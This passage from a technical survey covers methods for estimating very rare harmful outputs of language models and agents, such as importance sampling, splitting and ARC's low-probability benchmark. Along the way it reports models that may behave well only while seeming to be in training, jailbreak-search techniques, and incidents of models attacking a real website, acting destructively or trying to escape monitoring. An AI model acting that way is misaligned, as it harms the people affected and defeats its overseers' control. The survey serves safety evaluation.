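The profanity events depend on a score that adds up a learned value for each word. For ten-token texts at the highest threshold, the learned proposal for GPT-2 Small met the criterion with 64 samples, while plain sampling needed about 35,000. If training took as much compute as it did for the single-token events, it would use slightly more compute than the proposal saved. Training a proposal is worthwhile mainly when the event is very rare or when a tester reuses the proposal for many estimates.

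### Why the cross-entropy method did worse

Yang and colleagues used the same substitute objective as the score for several versions of the cross-entropy method, which refits the proposal to the highest-scoring samples. The classical version weights each of these samples by its importance weight. With a LoRA adapter, this version hardly made the events more common.

| Target token | Reference probability | Hits expected in 64,000 plain samples | Hits in 64,000 samples, weighted cross-entropy | Hit rate, Iterative Unalignment |
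|---|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 39 | 64 | 62% |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7 | 1 | 17% |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1 | 31% |

There is good evidence of amplification only for the first token, where the factor is about 1.6. In other experiments, the weighted version collapsed onto a narrow set of texts.

The cross-entropy method learns by raising the probability of texts it has already sampled. A batch of 128 ten-token texts contains 1,280 tokens, which will almost certainly not include a target with a probability of 10⁻⁸. The best texts in the batch are those in which the target was slightly more probable than usual. Refitting to them reinforces the tokens they contain, which may raise the target's probability very little. Iterative Unalignment computes how each parameter affects the target's probability, so it can raise that probability directly.

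The importance weights used for refitting can also degenerate. Each round kept only about 19 of the 128 texts, so one or two with large weights could determine most of the update. Without weights, the LoRA version concentrated on the texts it had selected, and its estimates were far too low.

The best cross-entropy results came from a random search over shifts to the model's activations or logits. Each round tried 128 random shifts, generated one text with each, and moved towards the average of the most successful 30%. This gave large gains over plain sampling for some ten-token texts, but no measurable gain at 50 tokens. This is probably partly because the search rewards only a high score, and its updates don't penalise departures from the original model, which accumulate over a longer text. A single text is also a noisy test of a shift with hundreds or thousands of components.

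A proposal's performance also depends on how it can change the model. When Yang and colleagues trained the same two kinds of shift with their own objective and penalty, the shifts did better than those from the cross-entropy search, but they lost more of their advantage than the LoRA version did as the accuracy requirement became stricter. Unlike a fixed shift, which is the same at every position and in every context, a change to the network's parameters can have a different effect in each.

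Another experiment used a version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo that looked two tokens ahead and used the substitute objective to choose which texts to copy. Over ten single-token events with probabilities from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, its average efficiency was 0.87 times that of plain sampling. Repeated copying left only a few distinct beginnings, which made the finished texts less varied.

### From rare words to harmful responses

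The single-token tests are useful because they have known reference probabilities, but they are unusually favourable to Iterative Unalignment because the substitute objective specifies the exact token that defines the event. A tester with that information could instead use the method that produced the reference probabilities, which covers every token in the vocabulary at once. The learned proposals would be most useful for events where no such method is available, but those events have no precise reference values at probabilities like 10⁻⁸.

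Response length is another gap. Yang and colleagues generated at most 50 tokens, whereas a detailed harmful answer may have hundreds, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. The weight has to include the reasoning tokens even if the judge scores only the answer. If each token multiplied the second moment of the weight by just 1.001, it would grow by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 tokens. Switching back to the original model early, as Angell and colleagues do, would prevent this growth, but it helps only if the early tokens largely decide the outcome. Angell and colleagues give a formula for reasoning models but tested only models that answer directly.

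Neither group tested a frontier model. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so only a closed model's developer, or someone the developer gives access to, could use them unmodified. Angell and colleagues suggest looking for proposals that need only the model's token probabilities and the ability to continue a given text.

For harms defined by meaning, the evidence comes from activation steering, and comparisons are reliable only down to probabilities of about 10⁻⁴. Iterative Unalignment has no results on such harms, but Yang and colleagues made a preliminary test of what happens when the substitute does not match the event. They took a proposal trained to produce the token "connect" and used it for events that also required other tokens, or that accepted other tokens instead. In both cases, the errors grew as the mismatch increased.

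A good substitute may be hard to find when the harmful output is something like a convincing fraud. For the profanity classifier, Yang and colleagues replaced the value of each word with its average under the proposal's next-token probabilities, which gave training a smooth signal. This works because the classifier adds up values for individual words. Such a sum can't replace a judge that scores the whole response, because the same words may appear in a phishing email and in a warning against one.

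## Rare outputs over random prompts

Angell and colleagues and Yang and colleagues keep the prompt fixed, so they would miss an untried prompt that makes the model misbehave every time. The probability of misbehaviour over randomly drawn prompts takes such prompts into account. Wu and Hilton (ICLR 2025) formalised the problem of estimating this probability for language models and built a benchmark for it. In the benchmark, the model answers each random prompt with its most probable next token, and the task is to estimate the probability that this token is a given target.

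Wu and Hilton's work came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how AI systems behave in the worst case. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives three reasons to care about such small probabilities. First, a model receives far more prompts in use than in training. Second, the prompts may change, because of attackers or for other reasons, and make a rare event common. Third, a model might behave well only while it seems to be in training. To catch such a model, ARC suggests defining a distribution of prompts broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model could receive in use, then estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over that distribution. That probability could be extremely small. If a single ten-token phrase triggered the behaviour, and each token of the prompt were drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary, the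 phrase would appear at a given place with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷.

### The benchmark

The benchmark's targets are far less rare than that. It uses three small transformer language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight prompt distributions. One distribution produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another fragments of Python code that end in a colon, and a third English words without any grammar. Prompts from a fourth start with "He screamed" or "She screamed" and continue with capital letters and punctuation. In all eight, the token at each position is independent of the others.

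Wu and Hilton ran the models on 2³² prompts (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. Every prompt has exactly one answer, so this one set of runs gives a reference probability for every token in the vocabulary. They picked 256 tokens at random from those with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was limited to about the computation of 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs. With that many plain samples, the expected number of hits is 0.66 for the most common targets and 0.00007 for the rarest. The reference probabilities for the rarest targets are based on only about four hits each, which gives them a relative error of 48%.

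### Searching for prompts that produce the target

Two of the methods apply importance sampling to the prompt. Both use the target token's logit, the number the model computes for a token before converting the numbers for all tokens into probabilities. The model outputs the token with the highest logit. The target's logit provides a graded score for any prompt, even one that is far from producing the target. A program can also compute the logit's gradient, which approximates how much the logit would change if a different token were at a given position in the prompt.

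Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) makes helpful tokens more common at each position separately. If pᵢ(u) is the original probability of token u at position i, the proposal is proportional to

pᵢ(u) × e^(sᵢ(u)/T)

where sᵢ(u) is the average gradient for that token at that position, and a smaller T gives a stronger tilt. With T = 1, a token whose score is 3 higher than another's gains a factor of 20 over it. The average is over prompts from the proposal itself, so the program has to alternate between updating the scores and updating the proposal. The importance weight of a prompt is a product of one ratio per position.

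ITGIS can't help when tokens matter only in combination. ARC gives the example of a target whose logit is high only if the last two tokens of the prompt are the same. If these are hexadecimal characters, each of the 16 characters helps only when the other position has the same character. On average no character is better than another, so the proposal stays the same as the original distribution.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) accounts for combinations of tokens by tilting the distribution over whole prompts. Its proposal is proportional to P(x)e^(M(x)/T), where P(x) is the original probability of prompt x and M(x) is the target's logit. MHIS samples from this distribution with a Markov chain. At each step, it picks a random position and computes the gradient there, then draws a replacement token, favouring those that should raise M(x) according to the gradient. It accepts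 or rejects the new prompt by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. The replacement step comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. The tester must also estimate the average of e^(M(x)/T) over prompts drawn from P, because it is part of the importance weights. The stronger the tilt, the more this average depends on prompts that plain sampling rarely finds.

Each step needs a full forward and backward pass through the model, even if the chain then rejects the new prompt. Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, in *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, add a quick gradient-based test that discards poor replacements before the model runs on them. They compared this version with the original on 350 targets. On the one-layer model, it cut the running time by 16.4% with similar accuracy, which allows about 20% more steps in the same time. On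 GPT-2, both versions' estimates were far off and tended to be too low. Cao and colleagues suspect that, at probabilities near 10⁻⁹, the chain rarely visited the prompts that produce the target, a problem that slightly faster steps do almost nothing to fix.

### Recombining activations

Sometimes no search can find an input that produces the rare output. For example, ARC describes a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code designed so that nobody can find an input with a chosen hash. Treating the hashes as random still gives the probability of a chosen hash immediately.

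Wu and Hilton's third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), likewise avoids having to find a prompt that produces the target. It uses the model's final activation, the list of numbers from which the model computes the logits:

1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the final activation for each.
2. Rescale the activations so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance (this is called whitening).
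3. Find the shortest vector in the rescaled space that would make the target the model's answer, and note its direction.
4. Split each activation into a part a along this direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, which gives n² artificial activations. The estimate is the fraction of them that make the target the model's answer.

After sorting the a parts, the program can find which of them would produce the target with a given b without checking every pair, so the computing time grows roughly in proportion to n.

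With 65,536 prompts there are about 4.3 billion pairs, the same as the number of prompts used for the references. Suppose the model outputs the target only if a and b are both unusually large, and that these two events are independent, with probability 10⁻⁴ each. The target probability is then 10⁻⁸. Among the recorded activations, a is large in about 6.6 and b is large in about 6.6, but almost certainly none has both. Combining them gives about 43 artificial hits out of 4.3 billion pairs, which matches the target probability of 10⁻⁸.

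The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. If large values of a and b never occur together, the true probability in the example is zero, but QLD still returns 10⁻⁸. The two parts also have to contribute about equally. If the event depended only on a, the recorded activations would probably not include a large enough value, and recombining them would not produce one.

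In Wu and Hilton's comparison, both search methods did better than QLD, which did better than a simple baseline that fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. ITGIS was better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

This ranking includes a correction that a tester could not make in practice. The loss function was infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, which turns a zero into b. They fitted a, b and c using the reference probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that these probabilities are what a tester is trying to estimate.

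### Splitting in the space of activations

Parulekar and Liu evaluate the methods without this correction and add their own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which runs adaptive splitting on final activations instead of prompts. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, and the event occurs when the score reaches zero.

1. Record and whiten the activations for 65,536 random prompts. Approximate their distribution with a formula in which each component independently follows a Student-t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but produces extreme values more often.
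2. Start with 2,000 recorded activations as particles.
3. At each level, replace the lowest 60% of the particles with copies of the others and move every particle 900 steps with a Markov chain. Stop when the level reaches zero.

About 40% of the particles survive each level, so a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels.

The chain uses Langevin moves. From a whitened activation u, it proposes

u + h × g(u) + √(2h) × ξ

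where h sets the step size, ξ is random normal noise, and g(u) is the gradient of the logarithm of the fitted density. This gradient pulls particles back towards ordinary activations. It contains no information about the target, so only the rising levels push the particles towards the event. Even so, it helps: during tuning, a chain without the gradient typically had about twice the loss, although it made twice as many steps.

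Activations form a smooth space in which the chain can take steps of any size. ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest targets because they found no prompt that produced them, a problem GA-AMLS largely avoids. However, even perfect splitting would be unbiased only for the fitted distribution, which may differ from the distribution of activations from real prompts.

The particles may also reach activations that no prompt produces. Nearly all points in the space are like this, because a finite number of prompts can produce only a finite number of activations. The estimate can still be right if the activations that produce the target have about the same total probability under the formula as under the real prompts, but the algorithm doesn't check this.

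The choice of formula can greatly affect the estimates. Parulekar and Liu varied the tails of the Student-t distribution and counted how many of 12 estimates for the two-layer model on hexadecimal prompts were at least 1,000 times too low. The count was 0 with heavier tails than their default, 1 with the default, and 11 with a normal distribution. For two other prompt distributions, the tails made little difference. They had tuned the method on targets with probabilities of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, which plain sampling can measure. Other testers could do the same, but a formula that fits well at 10⁻⁴ may still be badly wrong at 10⁻⁹.

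Repeating the run doesn't reveal this error. When Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times per target, the estimates for each target typically varied by about 25% or less. Across targets, the errors typically spread over a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the prompts. The chains seemed to move freely, with scores losing their correlation after about ten steps, so the fitted distribution is the more likely cause.

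GA-AMLS also takes a lot of computation. On the two-layer model, one estimate took 408 seconds, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. Based on the reported operation counts, one GA-AMLS estimate takes as much arithmetic as running the model on about 7.6 million prompts. With that many prompts, plain sampling could estimate a probability of 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 11%, and the same prompts would provide estimates for every other token. Running GA-AMLS on all 256 targets for one prompt distribution takes nearly half as much arithmetic as running the model on the 4.3 billion prompts used to compute the reference values. The method therefore makes most sense for a few very rare targets.

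### When underestimates cost more

The ranking of GA-AMLS and QLD depends on how heavily the loss function penalises underestimates, which Parulekar and Liu make adjustable. One setting penalises an estimate 1,000 times too low about as much as one 1,000 times too high, while another penalises the low estimate about 170 times as much as the high one. The table gives average losses over the eight prompt distributions, and lower is better.

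| Penalty | Layers | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal | 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| Roughly equal | 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| Roughly equal | 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| Higher for underestimates | 1 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| Higher for underestimates | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Higher for underestimates | 4 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

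QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from target to target. When underestimates are penalized more heavily, a few GA-AMLS estimates that are far too low make up most of its average loss. On the two-layer model, 93% of its loss under this penalty comes from hexadecimal prompts. These prompts are also why the two methods nearly tie when the penalties are equal. Without them, the average loss would have been 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD.

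ITGIS and MHIS come last under both penalties, whereas Wu and Hilton ranked them at the top. Unlike the earlier ranking, Parulekar and Liu's counts zeros as zeros. They also fixed an error in the public QLD program that had made its results worse.

QLD sometimes gives estimates that are far too low, although it seems to suit someone auditing a model for catastrophic behaviour, who would usually prefer an overestimate. Its average losses were 2,017 and 857 under the loss that penalises underestimates more heavily. Overestimates alone could not produce averages that high, because even an estimate of 1 for an event of probability 10⁻⁹ would add only about 20 to the loss.

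The uncertain references also make the methods harder to compare. With equal penalties, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beats QLD when the targets with the fewest reference hits are excluded. Its advantage is greatest for the rarest targets. QLD did better on the two-layer and four-layer models for targets with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

### How much of the difficulty is discreteness

MHIS and GA-AMLS use closely related scores for the same targets, but MHIS often finds nothing, while GA-AMLS nearly always returns a positive estimate. This difference doesn't establish that discrete text is the main obstacle, because the comparison isn't quite fair. GA-AMLS used about 40 times as much arithmetic on the two-layer model. It also skips the hardest part of the search, finding a prompt that produces the required activation, which nobody can do in the hash example.

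A chain can also move through a continuous space and still produce real prompts. Eshra and colleagues do this with their Gaussian numbers, using 200 of them for a prompt of 40 tokens. Each region of this space corresponds to one sequence of tokens, so the prompt changes when the chain crosses into another region. Every sample is a prompt that a tester can read, and the estimate needs no fitted distribution of activations. In four comparisons, the average estimates agreed with plain sampling, but the comparisons covered only probabilities that plain sampling could measure.

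The text itself is still discrete. All the points in a region have the same score, and different prompts can produce responses of the same length. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that such ties can bias the estimate and that their program does not correct for them.

The score can also jump. For Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B, the levels for response length rose from 637 tokens to 1,267 and then straight to the final threshold of 20,000. The jump caused no problem because about 93% of the responses that passed the second level also passed the last one.

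In both studies, the tester starts with a score that rises as outputs get closer to the event, a logit in one and a length in the other. Phishing emails have no such score, and moving to a continuous space doesn't provide one. The lack of a graded score is probably a greater obstacle than discreteness, although discreteness makes the search harder even when a good score is available.

### From one token to a harmful response

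ARC calls one-token events unrealistic, because a developer concerned about a particular token could block it. The more worrying behaviours involve long responses or plans that a model carries out in the world.

The prompts in the benchmark are unrealistic too, since independent tokens rarely form a sentence. Another language model could write realistic ones. ITGIS is not defined for such prompts and MHIS would need a new way to propose changes, but QLD and GA-AMLS need only a sample of activations. The choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of model. Eshra and colleagues estimated that Nemotron-Nano-9B wrote an overlong response to 54.5% of random prompts built from its own token embeddings, and to 0.93% of those built from the embeddings of a small Qwen model.

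ARC also argues that one-token events cover more than they seem to, because a judge's verdict can be a single token. In its example, GPT-4 is shown a model's code and asked whether it contains bugs, and the event is the answer "YES". One could define the phishing event in the same way. The event would then be precise, but the methods would still work poorly on it. Under greedy decoding, a very small change to the numbers that represent a prompt normally doesn't change the response, so the gradient that guides ITGIS and MHIS is normally zero. QLD and GA-AMLS could use the judge's activations, but nearly all the recorded ones would come from refusals, and the methods would have to extrapolate from those to the judge's activations for a phishing email.

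A tester could instead estimate the probability, over random prompts, of a token that tends to come before the harm. For example, a model might start its response with "Subject" when it writes the phishing email and with "I" when it refuses. Starting with "Subject" is a one-token event, and the gap between the two tokens' logits gives a graded score. But the estimate would miss emails that start differently and count responses that start with a subject line and end in a warning. The benchmark can't measure how often either happens, because its models output only one token.

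A tester could also draw realistic prompts at random, estimate the fixed-prompt probability of each with importance sampling, and average the results. This works only if no rare kind of prompt contributes much to the average. In the xenophobia example from Angell and colleagues, the riskier wording would contribute more than the original even if only one prompt in a million used it, and a sample of 10,000 prompts would miss it 99% of the time. The tester would have to search for such prompts using realistic text and complete responses, and neither the one-token benchmark nor the fixed-prompt experiments cover that kind of search.

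## Agents that act in many steps

A language-model agent is a model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes a tool call (such as a shell command or a database query), the program executes it, and the model reads the result before writing the next call. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to free disk space on a server. The rare event is that the run ends with the production database gone and no backup left.

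The judge for this event has to inspect the server, because the transcript alone may not show whether the database was lost. The same delete command is harmless on a test copy, and an agent that deletes the real database may restore it ten steps later. A definition based on the server's final state is more precise than most definitions of harmful text, but it is little help during a run, because the server may look the same as in a safe run until the agent issues the delete command.

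### What each method needs

An agent's run is random in its starting state, in what the model writes and in how the environment replies. Write hₜ for everything the agent has seen by step t, aₜ for its action, sₜ for the state of the environment and oₜ for the reply. If a proposal changes all three sources of randomness, the importance weight of a run is

[P(s₀)/Q(s₀)] × ∏ [P(aₜ | hₜ)/Q(aₜ | hₜ)] × [P(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ)/Q(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ)]

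where the reply oₜ stands for everything random that the environment does at that step. Any part that the tester leaves alone contributes a factor of exactly 1. A tester who steers only the model therefore needs the model's token probabilities, but doesn't need to know how likely a website was to return a particular page. A tester who also makes the website misbehave more often needs the probability of that misbehaviour under normal conditions. The weights still multiply over every token the agent writes, and a long run can contain tens of thousands.

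Splitting needs no probabilities, but it has to restart a run from the middle. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) states the general requirement that a simulator be able to resume from an intermediate state with fresh randomness. For an agent, that state includes the conversation so far and everything the agent has changed.

### Predicting which starting conditions lead to failure

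Researchers had applied rare-event methods to other agents years earlier, in simulated driving and robotics. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the probability f(x) that an agent fails from starting condition x. In the driving task, x was the shape of the track and failure meant hitting a wall. In the humanoid task, x was the simulated body's initial pose and failure meant falling over.

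They used the predictor to choose starting conditions by importance sampling. Let P(x) be the original probability of starting condition x, Q(x) the probability of sampling it, and f(x) the probability that it leads to failure. The outcome is still random once x is fixed, so the second moment of the estimate is Σ P(x)²f(x)/Q(x), which is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x). Suppose one starting condition in 1,000 is dangerous and leads to failure 1% of the time, while the rest are safe, so the target probability is 10⁻⁵. With a perfect predictor, every run starts from a dangerous condition, and the relative variance per run falls from about 100,000 to 99. If every starting condition had the same failure probability of 10⁻⁵, the predictor would give no gain, because this method changes only how runs start, not what happens afterward.

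The humanoid failed about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely to train a predictor on its own failures. Uesato and colleagues instead used data from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. This works if the weaker versions fail in related ways. To get within a factor of three of the reference probability 95% of the time, their method needed 750 episodes for driving and 15,000 for the humanoid. Plain sampling needed 11,000 and 510,000. The reference probabilities were estimated from 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes.

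They didn't compare their method with subset simulation or the cross-entropy method, arguing that neither would work well with a yes-or-no failure signal. They also warned that the estimate will often be too low if the predictor rates some dangerous conditions as safe.

### Changing the traffic

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied the cross-entropy method to a self-driving car among five other vehicles on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of highway. Each run was scored by its shortest time to collision. The proposal changed the other vehicles' starting positions, directions and speeds, and 404 parameters of a neural network that imitated human drivers. Under the learned proposal, the other vehicles tended to box the car in, and those behind it drove about 20% faster.

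The proposal changed the environment, so computing the importance weights required the probability of each traffic situation under normal conditions. O'Kelly and colleagues learned these probabilities from recordings of real highway traffic.

They report that the method produced dangerous situations 2 to 20 times as often as plain sampling. For an event with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, 100,000 samples from the fitted proposal distribution gave a standard error of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 14.1 × 10⁻⁶ for as many plain samples. But fitting the proposal took another 500,000 simulations. Plain sampling with all 600,000 would have had a standard error of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, roughly half that of the fitted proposal.

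A second test used a car that steered by camera images. Fitting the proposal took only 20,000 simulations, and the estimate took another 50,000. Counting all 70,000, the variance for the rarest event was about 2.5 times lower than plain sampling would have given. But the estimates were lower than those from plain sampling at all four danger thresholds, by factors of 1.5 to 2.3. This may be chance, since the samples overlap between thresholds, but a proposal that undersampled some kinds of accident would produce the same pattern.

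### Smoother levels

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced hard levels with gradually stronger exponential tilts. At each tilt, a Markov chain moves the samples, guided by the gradient of the safety score. A neural network reshapes the space so that neighbouring distributions overlap more, which improves the estimate of the ratio of their normalizing constants. The product of these ratios, corrected for samples that still fall short of failure, gives an estimate of p.

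The table gives the root-mean-square error over ten trials, as a percentage of p. All methods had the same simulation budget, and a full run of the new method took 50,000 to 100,000 simulations. For the two racing agents, the figures exclude any bias because the reference values were uncertain.

| System | Reference probability | Plain sampling | Adaptive splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
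| Hill-climbing car | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing agent with attention | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing agent with a world model | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Adaptive splitting worked well for the rockets but did worse than plain sampling for the hill-climbing car, whose failure region has a very irregular shape. The two racing agents had almost identical average rewards, 903 and 899, but one failed more than twice as often as the other.

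### Proposals that miss a kind of failure

In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied how such estimates can be wrong without anyone noticing. In a two-dimensional test with two failure regions and probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴, a cross-entropy proposal with a single Gaussian found only one region. Its estimates were about 50% too low, even though the relative error computed from its samples was mostly below 5%. Estimates from adaptive splitting were 30% to 40% too low. A mixture of two Gaussians did well.

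One remedy is to estimate an upper bound on the failure probability. A classifier learns a region that is guaranteed to contain every failure, and importance sampling estimates the probability of that region. The guarantee holds only if any inputs more extreme than those that cause a failure also cause one. This assumption is plausible when one car follows another and the inputs describe how sharply the leading driver accelerates or brakes. In a test of this case with 15 random inputs, the method used about 1,000 simulations to check whether the crash probability was below 10⁻⁸.

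A random-walk example from Bai and colleagues has ten failure regions, and missing the minor ones would cause less error there. The most probable region accounts for 74% of the failure probability p when p is 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ and 85% when p is 9.3 × 10⁻⁸, so an estimate that left out the other nine would be at most 26% too low.

### What a driving simulator supplies

These studies had many advantages that a tester of the disk-cleaning agent would lack. For example, time to collision falls as a crash approaches, so even safe runs get a graded score. Yang and colleagues use data deletion as their example of a failure that is easy to define but has no natural measure of progress toward it.

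The simulators also represent the environment's randomness as a fairly short list of numbers, from two for the hill-climbing car to about 500 for the highway, drawn from a stated distribution. Nobody has such a distribution for the servers, instructions and web pages an agent will encounter. Even for vehicles, Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the simulated and real distributions could lead to overconfidence. The assumption that Arief and colleagues rely on also has no obvious counterpart for agents, because tool calls have no natural order from mild to extreme.

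### Saving and copying a run

Simulators can save a state and restart from it, and this ability is becoming available for software agents. Developers are building systems that let agents undo mistakes and try several approaches from the same point, and these systems could also support splitting.

*SPROUT* (2026), a training method for software-engineering agents, saves the file system of a small virtual machine after every turn, together with the agent's conversation. It stores only what changed during the turn. To branch, it starts a new machine from the saved files and lets the same model continue. It doesn't save the machine's memory, so it works only if nothing important is still running between turns. *DeltaBox* (2026) does preserve running processes. It saves the state while the agent is waiting for the model's reply and can restore it within milliseconds if a frozen copy is still in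 memory.

Splitting is unbiased with any score, provided each copy continues with the same probabilities as the original. Several systems don't ensure this, at least for some tasks. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores only the tracked files in the agent's workspace, so if two branches share a database outside the workspace and one deletes it, the other will find it missing. *Agent libOS* (2026) doesn't restore the state of external providers, and when it copies a run, it drops pending actions and expired or revoked permissions. Dropping these is sensible for security, but a copy with fewer permissions than its parent may be less able to cause harm, which would make the estimate too low. *Planarian* (2026) comes closer because it saves local files, running processes and the affected state of remote services, even if a service has no save function.

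A tester would also have to isolate the copies from the real world. Splitting concentrates runs on the states closest to disaster, so hundreds of copies might hold working production passwords at the same time.

### Three stages of one per cent

Suppose the database can disappear only in three stages. The agent first finds the password for the production server, then deletes the database, then deletes the backups. Each stage has a probability of 1% given the one before, so p is 10⁻⁶. (For simplicity, nothing in this example restores the data.)

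The tester starts 1,000 runs and saves the state of each one that finds the password, about ten in all. They start 1,000 branches from these states, save those that delete the database, and start 1,000 more from those. If all survivors of a stage have the same prospects, each stage adds 0.99/(1,000 × 0.01), or 0.099, to the relative variance. The sum is 0.297, which gives a relative error of about 54%. (Multiplying the terms exactly gives 57%.)

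Plain sampling needs about 3.4 million complete runs for a relative error of 54%. If a run takes half an hour, that is nearly 200 years of agent time. The 3,000 partial runs would take about three weeks if each covered a third of a run, which is less by a factor of about 3,400. Running them in parallel would shorten the elapsed time much further.

### When the survivors differ

The calculation fails if a few survivors are much more dangerous than the rest. Suppose one in 100 agents that find the password has also written in its notes that the server is a test copy. Such an agent deletes the database 90% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the others. The average is still 1%, so p is still 10⁻⁶.

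The 1,000 initial runs now contain 0.1 mistaken agents on average. About 90% of experiments have none, and their estimates average 10⁻⁷, which is ten times too low. In the other 10%, the estimates average about ten times too high. The true relative error is roughly 300%. Starting 100,000 branches from the same ten survivors would hardly reduce it, because the error comes from which agents reached the first level.

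Increasing the initial runs to 50,000, with two branches from each of the roughly 500 survivors, brings the relative error back to about 55%. This still takes about 200 times less work than plain sampling, but the tester has to suspect the problem first. The server's files are identical in the two groups and only the agent's notes differ, so a score based on the files alone would be the same for all the survivors.

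A better score would predict the outcome from the whole run so far. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) trains such a predictor for agents that use websites. It labels each partial run by whether the agent has already made a serious error that it never corrects. There are plenty of ordinary task failures to train on, but almost no one-in-a-million disasters. A developer could follow Uesato and colleagues and train on runs from earlier or less safe versions of the model, with the same risk that those versions fail in different ways.

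### Starting in the middle

One shortcut is to skip the first stage and write the dangerous situation by hand. Anthropic did something similar when it tested Claude Mythos Preview on coding tasks with prefilled beginnings, according to a summary of the model's system card in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. The model acted destructively in 18% to 25% of these cases, compared with 40% to 48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

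Such a rate can serve as one factor in the product. Estimating p also requires the probability that the agent reaches such a situation by itself, and the prefilled situations must resemble the ones it would reach. In the example above, hand-written beginnings without the mistaken note would give a second-stage probability of 0.1% instead of 1%. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026) deals with the same problem when it combines separately simulated scenarios. It reweights the runs of the second scenario so that their starting states match the states in which the first one ends, which works only if the two sets of states overlap. It estimates how common each state is by smoothing over the sampled ones. This is practical for states made of a few numbers, but there is no comparable way to estimate how common a particular combination of notes,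 files and permissions is.

### Evidence on language-model agents

No published study appears to have validated a rare-event estimator against a reference probability on a language-model agent that uses tools. In the closest work, Yang and colleagues cite agents as their motivation but tested Iterative Unalignment only on text, as Liu and colleagues did with Weighted Ensemble. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) runs many copies of a closed-model agent in parallel, discarding weak ones and copying strong ones as splitting does. It aims to improve task performance, so it provides no evidence about small probabilities.

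The available evidence comes instead from counting events over a very large number of runs. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. None triggered the most serious alert, and about 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate one, many of them during deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. If there were 20 million independent runs and the monitor missed nothing, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of the most serious events would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per run. A company with a billion runs a year could still expect up to 150 such events annually.

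The summary of the Mythos Preview card gives rates per completion (one model response). Attempts to get around restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%. A run can contain many completions. If each run contained 200, unauthorised transfers could occur in up to one run in 2,500.

Monitoring can also change the quantity it measures. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a classifier that blocks a tool call and ends the task when a model aggressively probes its test environment or tries to escape. When a run ends this way, the tester can't see what the agent would have done next. A flag from the classifier could still serve as a level for splitting if the tester let copies of the run continue in a sealed environment.

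It is hard to estimate the probability of future failures from counts of past ones, because failures can share a cause in the environment. In 2026 Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and identified four models that had reached the open internet during security tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The same outside partner had built the tests in all the cases. Dividing the number of incidents by 481 million would give a tiny rate, but the same behaviour might be common in the next misconfigured test.

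## Estimates that never sample the rare event

Most of the methods described so far have to produce the event at least once, because otherwise their estimate is zero. Some researchers instead measure something more common and calculate the small probability from it. This can take far fewer samples, but the result depends on an assumption about a range where nobody has data.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

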